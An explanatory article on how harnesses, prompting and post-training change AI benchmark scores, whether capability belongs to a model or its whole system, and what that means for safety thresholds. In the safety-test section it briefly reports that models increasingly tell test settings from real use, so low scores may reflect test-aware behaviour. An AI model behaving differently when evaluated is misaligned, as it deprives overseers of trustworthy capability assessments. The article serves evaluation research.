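# Post-training enhancements, agent harnesses and whether AI capability belongs to the model or the whole system

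## Models, systems and the claim about where capability lies

AI developers describe what a new model can do mainly through its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A score often serves as a capability figure, a single number that stands for what the model can do. But a tester can only get a score by running the model inside other software, with particular instructions, tools and limits on computing, and changing these can change the score a lot. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games with one set of supporting software and 98.6% with another, at the same reasoning setting, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

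Researchers and companies disagree about what to conclude from such results. Some conclude that capability belongs to the whole system, so no fixed figure exists for the model alone. Others hold that the surrounding software only brings out what the model could already do. The dispute matters for safety because companies use test results to decide which models need stricter safeguards.

### From a base model to a working system

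A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Its weights, the numerical values inside the network, determine how it responds, and two copies with the same weights are the same model wherever they run. Developers set the weights in stages. During pre-training, they adjust the weights so that the network predicts the next fragment of text across a very large general collection. This produces a base model, which continues a passage fluently but often fails to follow an instruction.

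Further training makes a raw model more useful. In fine-tuning, developers adjust the weights on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to requests. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule rates the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, compares the raw model to an engine. He compares a reasoning model, which developers have optimised to write out intermediate steps and check its own work more, to a stronger engine that costs more to run.

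Even after all this training, the model only turns text into text. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* explains that it cannot open a file, run a command or check whether it was right. The harness, which many sources call a scaffold, does those jobs. It is the software around a model that supplies prompts and tools and manages its history. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness's work into six functions. A harness converts raw feedback into a form the model can use, selects and formats the text of each prompt, controls retries and stopping, carries out actions, stores memory between steps, and enforces permissions and budgets. The system is the model together with its harness, tools, settings and computing budget.

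A post-training enhancement is any technique that raises performance after pre-training, whether or not it changes the weights. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* sorts these techniques into five groups: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that improvements increasingly come from these kinds of techniques, although more computing power in initial training still helps.

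| Technique | Changes the weights? | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes | The model's responses, through chosen examples |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | The model's responses, through scored attempts |
| Prompts | No | The text the model receives |
| Tools | No | The actions the harness can carry out |
| Memory handling | No | How much of the earlier work stays in the prompt |
| Token budget | No | The maximum amount of text the model may read and write during a task |
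| Number of attempts | No | How many tries count, and how to choose among them |

The two halves of the table overlap in practice. Epoch AI notes that some tools require one-time fine-tuning to teach the model to use them. Developers also post-train models with particular harnesses, so *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that a harness specification record the accompanying model version and configuration. The weights of such a model are already adapted to one harness, so testing it in another is not a neutral test of the model.

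### One coding task from prompt to grade

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that must fix a security flaw in a program that lets a user log in with an empty password field. An agent here is a model that a harness calls repeatedly so that the model can act on its surroundings. OpenAI's coding harness, Codex CLI, could run such a task, and Bolin (2026) explains how the harness works in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

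The harness first assembles a prompt. The prompt contains general instructions, which can differ from model to model, and a list of tools with the format for calling each one. It also specifies which folders the agent may write to, when the agent must ask permission, and the current working folder. The request to repair the login comes last. Software converts the text into tokens, the short units that a language model processes, and the model produces more tokens in response.

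The model's response is either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that prints the file containing the login code. The model executes nothing itself, so the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A second request might edit the file, and a third might run the tests, whose error messages then enter the next prompt. Each new prompt contains the whole of the old one because the model retains no memory between steps beyond what the harness puts back in the prompt. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes this reliance on the harness central to its analysis.

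A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and each one adds to the history. Every model has a context window, a limit on the number of tokens it can handle in one query, including its own output. When the history passes a set length, the Codex harness therefore replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction. In an early version of Codex, the user had to trigger compaction manually, and a written summary replaced the history. Codex now compacts the history automatically, and the shorter version includes an encrypted item meant to preserve the model's understanding of the earlier conversation.

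The repair can succeed or fail depending on what this trimming keeps. If the summary omits the name of a failing test, the model has no other record of it. In an engineering post on harnesses for long-running applications, Anthropic describes a case in which compaction was not enough for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to perform strongly on long tasks. The engineers turned to full resets, in which a new agent starts with an empty context and a handoff document from the previous agent. The resets made each run more complex and expensive but required no change to the model.

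The loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool call. A grader, which can be a program, another language model or a person, then scores some aspect of the result. For the login task, Anthropic lists tests that confirm the program now rejects empty and missing passwords, a second model that rates the quality of the code, and a check that the security log records a blocked login. This list shows the range of possible graders, but most coding evaluations rely on tests and a quality rating. Graders usually check the final state of the environment. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, for example, the grader looks for the reservation in the database.

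Even when the weights, harness and task are fixed, the tester still has to choose how many attempts to allow and how to count them, because the system can pass once and fail the next time. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of its trials, which has about a 42% chance of passing three in a row. If the trials are independent, its chance of passing at least one of three is about 98%.

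### The argument from fixed weights

Nothing between the first prompt and the grade altered the model, and yet several choices along the way could have altered the score. This observation supports an argument in three steps:

1. The measured capability of a model changes greatly while its weights stay fixed.
2. A property that changes while a thing stays fixed does not belong to that thing alone.
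3. Therefore capability does not belong to the model alone.

Step 1 is an empirical claim. Zhang, Xu and colleagues collect cases that support it. In one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a set of software-engineering problems under a standardised harness and 55.4% under Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. They compare such gaps with the differences of two to four percentage points that papers commonly present as meaningful advances in models.

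Step 2 is a general principle, and weight is a familiar example. An astronaut weighs about a sixth as much on the Moon as on Earth, although her body has not changed, because weight depends on both the body and the gravity around it. Her mass, unlike her weight, belongs to the body and is the same in both places.

Step 1 concerns *measured* capability, but the conclusion in step 3 concerns capability itself, so the argument also needs the assumption that a changed score means a changed capability. Many researchers assume this without saying so. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the field's implicit habit of treating a capability as good performance on some type of task, and calls for a rigorous, shared definition. Someone who thinks capability can stay the same while scores change, as an object's mass stays the same while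 its weight changes, can accept every score in step 1 and still reject step 3.

### Three readings of the same scores

Zhang, Xu and colleagues write B(M, H) for the benchmark score of model M under harness H. This notation helps separate three positions on what a capability is. All three accept that B changes when H changes.

On the **system reading**, capability belongs to the model and harness together, and the model alone has no capability score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues observe that people treat the same score as a property of the model, the benchmark or the agent, and they regard only the last use as well defined. They argue that on long tasks a better model may make fewer mistakes, but the harness affects how quickly error messages reach the model and how much relevant information stays in its context. *Doc2Harness* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from a benchmark called Harness-Bench,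 that evaluators should report ability for a model-harness configuration and not attribute it to the base model alone. TNW makes a similar point in the headline *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Narayanan and Kapoor make a parallel claim about safety, chiefly about misuse, in *AI safety is not a model property*.

The **revealing reading** places capability in the model. On this reading, a model under a poor harness keeps abilities that its score doesn't show, just as a car in heavy traffic keeps its top speed. The capability of M is close to the highest value that B(M, H) reaches across well-made harnesses, and elicitation is the effort to reach that value. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, says stronger models raise a ceiling, while the harness determines how much of that capability becomes reliable work. *Towards More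 Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a restrictive harness can artificially cap a model. OpenAI took this view in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), where an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of a game once the harness retained its reasoning and used compaction. In philosophy, Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) attributes capabilities to the model and examines what it means to have one.

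Those who hold this view need a way to distinguish a harness that removes an obstacle from one that does part of the task. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues write that a harness that is hard for a particular model to use may prevent the model from exercising its underlying abilities, while one with extensive support for a specific task may contribute part of the solution.

The **relational reading** treats capability as a relation between a model and stated conditions. It resembles the astronaut's weight, which an engineer can give exactly for Earth or the Moon if she names the place. A model then has many capability figures, each true under its own conditions. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* also supports this view, since it describes scores as conditional on the configuration that produced them. It recommends that reports include the model version, harness, tool privileges, policy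 on retries and time limits, and token use where available. *Foundational Challenges* formalizes a related idea, in which a model has a capability only "over domain A", meaning a specified range of inputs.

The readings can use the same facts, as an older set of distinctions shows. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, distinguishes three kinds of capability. Contextual capabilities are what a system can do now, with the access it currently has. Reachable capabilities are what it could do after obtaining further resources from its present position, and absolute capabilities are what it could do given any resources at all. In the paper's example, GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but with web access it could find a calculator and add them that way. Absolute capabilities stay constant when access widens, which suits the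 revealing reading, while contextual capabilities are relational by definition. The paper nevertheless takes the system, including its prompts, as its unit. It does not settle where the system ends, because it counts scaffolding prompts among the system's parts and also lists scaffolding among the outside resources that widen its reach.

### What the choice changes in a safety test

Many AI companies have published safety policies with capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* defines these as levels at which specific capabilities would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. A threshold judgement places a model above or below such a level. For example, a company might test whether a model can break into computer networks, using a harness its own staff built, and find that the model falls short of the threshold.

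On the system reading, the company has cleared only one system. A customer with a better harness operates a different system, so the test gives no assurance about it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a model may lack offensive cyber capabilities by itself but show them once its prompt includes the documentation for attack software. They conclude that a new system prompt alone can justify a new audit, and they recommend auditing any proposal to widen a system's access to outside resources.

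On the revealing reading, the company can use the result to say something about the model in general, but only if the testers came close to the model's best performance, since weak elicitation would make the result too low. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, include adequate elicitation among the core assumptions behind safety evaluations, and they want regulation to make developers identify and justify such assumptions openly. Epoch AI proposes that company policies include a "safety buffer" between the measured score and the threshold, to allow for performance that enhancements developed after the test could elicit.

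If capability is a relation between a model and the conditions of its use, a policy's capability threshold is incomplete until the policy specifies the tools, the token budget, the number of attempts and the user's skill. Otherwise, two companies could reach opposite judgements about the same model even if both measured correctly.

Control over those conditions weakens after release. Anyone who has the weights, whether they were published or stolen, can build a new harness around the model or fine-tune it further, and Epoch AI stresses that many more actors can afford most enhancements than can afford pre-training. Testing before release has also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so a low score may reflect how the model behaves when tested as well as a lack of ability. They also report that several companies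 added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

It is also harder to show that a model is below a threshold than to show that it is above. One successful attack in a fair test proves that at least one system containing the model can carry it out, but a failure may come from the model, the harness, the budget or the task. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails all of many trials, the task is most likely broken, and that testers should check the task and its graders before concluding that the agent is incapable.

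## Reviews that convert enhancements into training compute

To decide how wide a safety margin to keep below a danger threshold, a company needs to know how much post-training enhancements typically add. Published results are hard to compare. If one technique adds ten percentage points on a mathematics benchmark and another adds ten points on a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the two figures do not show which technique helped more. In December 2023, Epoch AI published the first systematic review that tried to solve this problem, by Tom Davidson, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Pablo Villalobos and Guillem Bas. They examined fourteen techniques and, where they had enough data, expressed the benefit of each in terms of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

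### The compute-equivalent gain

Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, and the pattern is regular enough that researchers fit curves to it, which they call scaling laws. Davidson and colleagues use these curves to put improvements on different benchmarks into one unit. Their compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the benefit of an enhancement. The calculation has four steps:

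1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ operations scores 60% on a benchmark, and a new prompting technique raises its score to 70%. If a model without the technique would need 5 × 10²⁴ training operations to reach 70%, the compute-equivalent gain is 5.

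The method assumes efficient training, so that C and C′ are the smallest amounts of compute that reach the two scores. It also does not specify which model size to use for the comparison. The developer could measure how much larger the unenhanced model must be to score 70%, or how much smaller the enhanced model could be and still score 60%. If 4 × 10²³ operations were enough to train the smaller model, the gain by the second definition would be only 2.5. The two definitions agree only when an enhancement helps small and large models equally, and many techniques help large models more.

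### Gains and costs in the 2023 review

The table lists six of the techniques, with at least one from each of the review's five types. It shows the one-time compute used for fine-tuning as a share of the original training compute, and the compute needed to run the model as a multiple of what it needed before the enhancement.

| Technique | Type | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
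|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Tool use | Over 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | About 0.1% | 1× |
| WebGPT | Tool use | Over 13 on one question-answering benchmark | About 0.01% | 1× |
| Chain of thought | Prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10× |
| LATS agent | Scaffolding | Over 10 on one coding benchmark | None | About 80× |
| Verification | Choice among answers | Over 26 on one mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200× |
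| InstructGPT | Fine-tuning data | Over 3,900 on instruction following, none on many benchmarks | About 0.31% | 1× |

Toolformer is a small model that researchers fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine and several other tools. For WebGPT, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on recordings of people answering questions with a web browser. Chain-of-thought prompting puts a few examples of step-by-step reasoning into the prompt, so that the model reasons the same way before it answers. LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) tries several possible actions at each step, estimates how promising each one is and explores the best further. In verification, a model writes 100 candidate solutions and a fine-tuned copy of it picks the one most likely to be correct. InstructGPT is GPT-3 fine-tuned on examples of people following instructions and trained by reinforcement learning based on human preferences.

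Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, so laws that select models by training compute would not cover most of these improvements. Running costs vary far more, and their importance depends on the use. Someone who wants to carry out one dangerous task can easily afford to run a model at 100 times the usual cost, but a company serving millions of users pays the extra cost on every request.

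### Why the figures are rough

Davidson and colleagues took scores from the papers that introduced the techniques rather than running their own experiments. Those papers rarely include a matching unenhanced model, so the reviewers looked for cases where a small enhanced model beat a larger unenhanced one. For example, Toolformer beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train, and Toolformer took 1.5 × 10²². An unenhanced model would have needed more than GPT-3's compute to match Toolformer's scores, so the enhancement was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. Such comparisons give only a lower bound, which is why many entries in the table begin with "over".

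These lower bounds are less conservative than they look, because several sources of error inflate the figures. Researchers tend to publish results on the benchmarks where their technique does well. Toolformer and GPT-3 also come from different model families, so tools may not account for all of the difference in their performance.

The figure of 9 for chain of thought shows how large such errors can be. It comes from the PaLM family of models, in which the version with 62 billion parameters (individual weights) beat the 540-billion version on grade-school mathematics once it had chain-of-thought prompts. The largest PaLM model had received too little training for its size, so its scores were lower than its compute should have produced. This made the smaller model's improvement look more valuable. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with newer models, the gain was between 1.2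 and 2 on seven of eight datasets. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the calculation gave no meaningful result. Part of the drop from 9 is due to the choice of tasks, since the newer tests were mostly less mathematical.

A high gain can also mean that extra training compute barely raises scores on a particular benchmark, so a few more points correspond to an enormous amount of compute. Minerva is a version of PaLM fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, so the gain was over 67. Using a fitted scaling curve, the reviewers estimated a gain of 1,700, or 1.2 million when Minerva also generated many answers and submitted the most common one. They regarded some of these estimates as implausibly high. On an easier mathematics benchmark, the same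 method gave a gain of 5 for fine-tuning alone and 6 when Minerva also submitted its most common answer.

Some agents have no such figure. One system in the review connected GPT-4 to laboratory robots and used them to synthesise chemicals. A model without tools cannot do this however long its developer trains it, so C′ does not exist for this system.

Even a reliable gain on one benchmark is weak evidence of a gain on other tasks. Toolformer had a translation system among its tools and still showed no significant improvement in translation. InstructGPT's figure of 3,900 is based on how often human judges preferred its answers, which is what its developers had trained it for. Its gain was over 130 on a test of truthfulness and on two summarisation tests, but it gained little or nothing on many others. Extra pre-training usually helps across a wide range of tasks, so a twentyfold increase in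 training compute improves a model much more overall than an enhancement with a gain of 20 in one domain. A narrow gain can still matter a great deal for safety if it is in a domain such as chemical synthesis.

### Whether gains multiply

An evaluator setting a safety margin also needs to know how much several enhancements add when combined. Davidson and colleagues suspected that when techniques serve the same task, their combined gain falls well short of the product of their separate gains. Two techniques that are each worth a 10-fold increase in training compute would then be worth much less than a 100-fold increase together. However, they found too few studies that tested techniques both separately and together to check this.

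One of their examples does show techniques accumulating. AlphaCode's developers added six techniques, one after another, to a one-billion-parameter version of the model, which was built for programming contests. The share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Two of the six produced nearly all of the increase, and three lowered the score slightly.

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (March 2024), Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate the combined gain from these enhancements and how fast it grows. They wanted to know how dangerous a stolen or openly released model could become as other people improve the software around it. They first reduced each gain to reflect a hypothetical average task. For example, WebGPT had a gain above 220 on one benchmark when combined with another technique, but they entered it as 8.

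They then allowed for overlap by raising the smaller of two gains to a power between 0 and 1, called composability, before multiplying the two. At 1 the gains multiply in full, and at 0 the weaker technique adds nothing. They gave few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains several solved examples, a gain of 26. Chain of thought had a gain of 3 and a composability of 0.5 with few-shot prompting, so the combined gain was 26 × 3^0.5, or about 45.

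To combine the five types, they ranked the type totals from largest to smallest, as C₀ to C₄, and used the formula

total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

with M set at 0.6. The final totals in their table are 169 for data, 161 for choice among answers, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. With these numbers the formula gives about 45,000, while plain multiplication would give over 860 million. If M is 0.3, the result drops to about 1,200, and if M is 0.8, it rises to about 2.4 million. The forecast therefore depends mostly on a constant that Lifland and colleagues themselves call arbitrary.

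Their central estimate was that the combined gain grows about tenfold a year, with a range of fourfold to fortyfold across the values of M they considered defensible. Lifland's best guess in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* is that software progress as a whole gives about a 6.3-fold gain a year. Enhancements are only one part of that progress, so the tenfold figure looks high, although the two estimates use different methods.

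The best evidence that gains multiply when techniques are combined came from LATS and ReAct, a simpler method in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions. On HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several documents, Lifland and colleagues credited ReAct with a gain of 9 percentage points, LATS with 39 and the combination with 49. They converted these gains into compute multipliers of about 4, 400 and 1,850, so the combined gain was slightly larger than the product of the separate ones. They had expected LATS to make ReAct redundant. But the conversion assumes that the 15-point difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 represents a tenfold difference in compute, and it extrapolates from there to 49 points. The raw scores support only the more modest conclusion that the two techniques overlapped very little on this one benchmark.

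Running costs complicate the forecast too. Lifland and colleagues put the cost of LATS at about 168 times that of a single answer, a figure they confirmed with its developers. That is about twice the estimate in the 2023 review and above the 100-times limit they had set for counting something as an enhancement. Newer techniques generally use more computing at run time, which accounts for part of the growth they measured. On the other hand, they left out enhancements whose gains they could not quantify, and they guessed that the two errors roughly cancel.

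They also expected limits to how far enhancements could improve a given model. They thought nobody could realistically enhance GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, enough to match GPT-4 at competitive programming. If each model has such a limit for a given task, a growth rate taken from a series of ever larger models will overstate what an attacker could do with one stolen model.

By the end of the project, Lifland and colleagues concluded that the compute-equivalent gain has serious flaws. They recommended experiments that apply combinations of enhancements to the same model and track its raw scores on tasks relevant to danger. METR's experiment with GPT-4 measured enhancements in this way. Researchers can also measure compute-equivalent gains under controlled conditions, at least for small models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* compared how much compute a scaled-down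 version of GPT-2 needed to reach the same accuracy in predicting text, with and without particular changes to the training algorithm. It tested whether some improvements work only at large scale. If some enhancements also work only at large scale, gains measured on small models would be a poor guide to gains on large ones.

### What became of the 2023 techniques

Developers have since built several of these techniques into training. If a prompt makes a model reason better, the developer can collect the model's successful reasoning and fine-tune the model on it, so that it reasons that way without the prompt. Davidson and colleagues describe an early case from 2022, in which fine-tuning a model on its own chains of reasoning improved its scores on several benchmarks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that chain of thought once worked only in large models, but that smaller models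 can now use it, partly because developers fine-tune for it.

Chain-of-thought prompting had limits even before this. *To CoT or not to CoT?* combined results from over 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, and found large benefits mainly in mathematics and logic. On a broad test of knowledge, it made almost no difference unless the question or the answer contained an equals sign. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) reports that it lowers performance on some tasks that a model has to learn from examples in the prompt.

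The benefit of telling a model to think step by step has mostly gone for models trained to reason. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 198 graduate-level science questions, asking each question 25 times per condition. Among non-reasoning models, "Think step by step" raised average performance by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with an instruction to answer directly. Among reasoning models, it added 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did 3.3% worse. The reasoning models also took 20–80% longer to respond when given the prompt. Many of the non-reasoning models wrote out some reasoning even without the prompt, so comparing it with an instruction to answer directly exaggerates its benefit in normal use.

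Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, separately tested the two common versions of chain-of-thought prompting. One adds the sentence "Let's think step by step", and the other shows the model worked solutions written by people. The researchers tested three models on grade-school mathematics problems. Mathstral was trained specifically for mathematical reasoning, Llama 3.1 had no such specialisation, and Qwen2.5 was a general model with strong results on reasoning tests.

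| Model | Problem only | With "Let's think step by step" | Best result with human-written solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

Both versions still helped Llama a great deal. On one problem, Llama immediately gave a wrong answer and then tried to support it with paragraphs of confused arithmetic, while Mathstral worked through the steps unprompted and got it right. The short sentence raised Mathstral's score by about two points, and the human-written solutions lowered it by almost ten. Pushkin and colleagues attribute the loss to the effort of imitating somebody else's style and format. Their results fit this explanation, because Mathstral scored up to 83.6% when the examples were its own solutions, written in its usual style.

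Answer format can distort such comparisons more crudely. With a single human-written example, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% when a program searched its output for the dataset's special answer marker, and 86.9% when the testers asked the model to state its final number. A tester who relied on the marker would have concluded that the model could hardly do arithmetic.

Neither study covers a frontier model from 2026, and Pushkin and colleagues tested only small models from 2024. Their results still matter for elicitation, because developers were using human-written examples as a standard way to evaluate new models, and a prompt that counted as good elicitation in 2022 can make a later model look weaker than it is. Mathstral's official score on this benchmark was 77.1%, nearly seven points below its score with no examples.

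In the newer estimates, training for reasoning has also produced larger gains than the old prompt did. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, estimates the compute-equivalent gain for pairs of models with and without such training. OpenAI's o1 had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions. Across the models and benchmarks with enough data, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and there was little improvement on creative writing or on guessing where a photograph was taken.

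These estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about which models to compare. For Anthropic's models, the researchers had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. On that assumption, about half of the gain came from the training and half from letting the model think for longer, which increased its output by a factor of 10 to 20. Training the model to reason removed the need to prompt it to do so, but much of the benefit still depends on how much computing a user pays for at run time.

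The evidence that training has absorbed other enhancements is less direct. Fine-tuning on instructions and human preferences, the technique behind InstructGPT, was already standard practice by 2023. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar 1* says the training of GPT-5.2 Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro included planning and tool use. Early agents such as AutoGPT had to rely on elaborate prompts for both. Denain, who co-wrote the 2023 review, also co-wrote Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), which predicts that prompt-based arrangements of several agents are "unlikely to persist". None of this measures how much the older software still adds to a newer model, and models trained to use tools still depend on the harness to use them.

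These changes make it risky to apply gains from 2023 to current models. The first step of the calculation requires a score without the enhancement, but the ordinary score of a model trained to reason already includes much of the benefit of chain of thought. An evaluator who widened the safety margin by the old factor of 9 for chain-of-thought prompting would count that benefit twice, and would make no allowance for techniques invented after the review appeared.

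## Experiments that change the weights after pre-training

In March 2024 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an experiment of the kind that Lifland and colleagues recommended. METR used several versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 to estimate roughly how large a safety margin evaluators should keep. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the experiment separates the effects of OpenAI's own post-training from those of METR's later work on tools and prompts.

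### Post-training and harness gains in GPT-4

METR assembled 195 tasks in twelve families, including programming puzzles, repairs to faulty servers, easy hacking exercises and questions that require web research. It gave each attempt a budget of 500,000 tokens, intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would use. Success rates had levelled off by that point, so a larger budget would probably have changed little.

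METR first ran successive versions of GPT-4 in one simple harness with only a command line and Python. The base model, whose prompt included a worked example of an agent's behaviour, completed 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 version, which had OpenAI's post-training, completed 30%. This gain was about as large as that from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's most elaborate harness.

METR then kept the June 2023 version and improved the harness, adding tools for editing files, browsing, viewing images and structured reasoning. In the final harness, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a reward model, a copy of GPT-4 fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions, picked one. Success rose from 30% to 38%, but each figure had a margin of error of six points, and the difference was not statistically significant. The harness work may have added nothing, or considerably more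 than eight points. Making performance worse was easier. AutoGPT and another open-source agent performed noticeably worse than METR's simplest harness with the same model.

METR gave two reasons why its estimates might be too high. It had chosen tasks partly because agents at the time had some success on them, which exaggerates the differences between those agents. It had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the 5% figure was probably too low.

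The estimates may also have been too low. The tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities, which OpenAI may have done less to improve, leaving more room for easy gains. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which allowed supervised training on examples and probably adjusted only part of the model. METR also left out some obvious techniques, such as using human demonstrations to fine-tune the model that chooses actions.

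The jump from 5% to 30% is the largest in the experiment, but it does not support the argument from fixed weights. That argument depends on cases in which the score changes while the weights stay the same, and OpenAI's post-training changed the weights. If a model is its weights, the base model and the June 2023 version are different models, and each can have its own capability, so the jump does not show that capability lies outside the weights. It does show that a base model's score greatly understates what a developer can build from it.

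Someone who holds the revealing reading can also treat fine-tuning as elicitation. On this view, the base model already had the ability to do 30% of the tasks, and post-training only made that ability easier to reach. Researchers have tested a version of this claim for reinforcement learning.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

The dispute is about reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, which developers use to train models for mathematics and programming. If this training teaches new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model cannot solve no matter how many attempts it gets.

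Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving both models many attempts at each problem, up to 1,024 on some benchmarks, and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. In one experiment, they trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition mathematics problems, then tested it on 821 more from the same collection and on MATH500, a separate set of 500.

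| Training steps | Competition problems, 1 attempt | Competition problems, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The trained model did far better on both sets with one attempt, but with 256 attempts the base model matched and eventually overtook it. The same pattern appeared with other model families, in programming, and in problems that include images. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition questions, a base model solved 23 at least once and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those.

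Lucky guesses do not explain much of this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found sound reasoning in at least one attempt for 24 of the 25 problems. A lucky guess is even less likely in programming, because a program has to pass every test. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have written them, but this analysis covered only two problems.

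Some of the rise from 10.2% to 25.1% at one attempt may come from learning to present an answer properly, which a better prompt might also have achieved. Yue and colleagues deliberately gave the base models no worked examples, and without examples base models often produce badly formatted or nonsensical answers.

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, had a different effect. DeepSeek had fine-tuned a small Qwen model on long solutions written by its much stronger model R1, and the distilled model beat its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can give a model new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning mostly makes existing ones more likely. Their largest models had 32 billion parameters. They leave open whether much longer training, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment would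 change the result.

The usual training rule helps to explain the limit. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set it out. The model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and each attempt earns a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Training then strengthens or weakens each attempt in proportion to its advantage:

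advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4, so the update makes the successful solution more likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from problems that are too hard for it.

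Cai and colleagues tried to get around this by adding a teacher's solutions. In each of three rounds, they found the problems that a model needed many attempts to solve or failed to solve in 256, fine-tuned the model on the teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The method widened the set of problems the models could solve, but a gain from a teacher's solutions fits what Yue and colleagues found about distillation, so the result does not show that reinforcement learning can do this alone.

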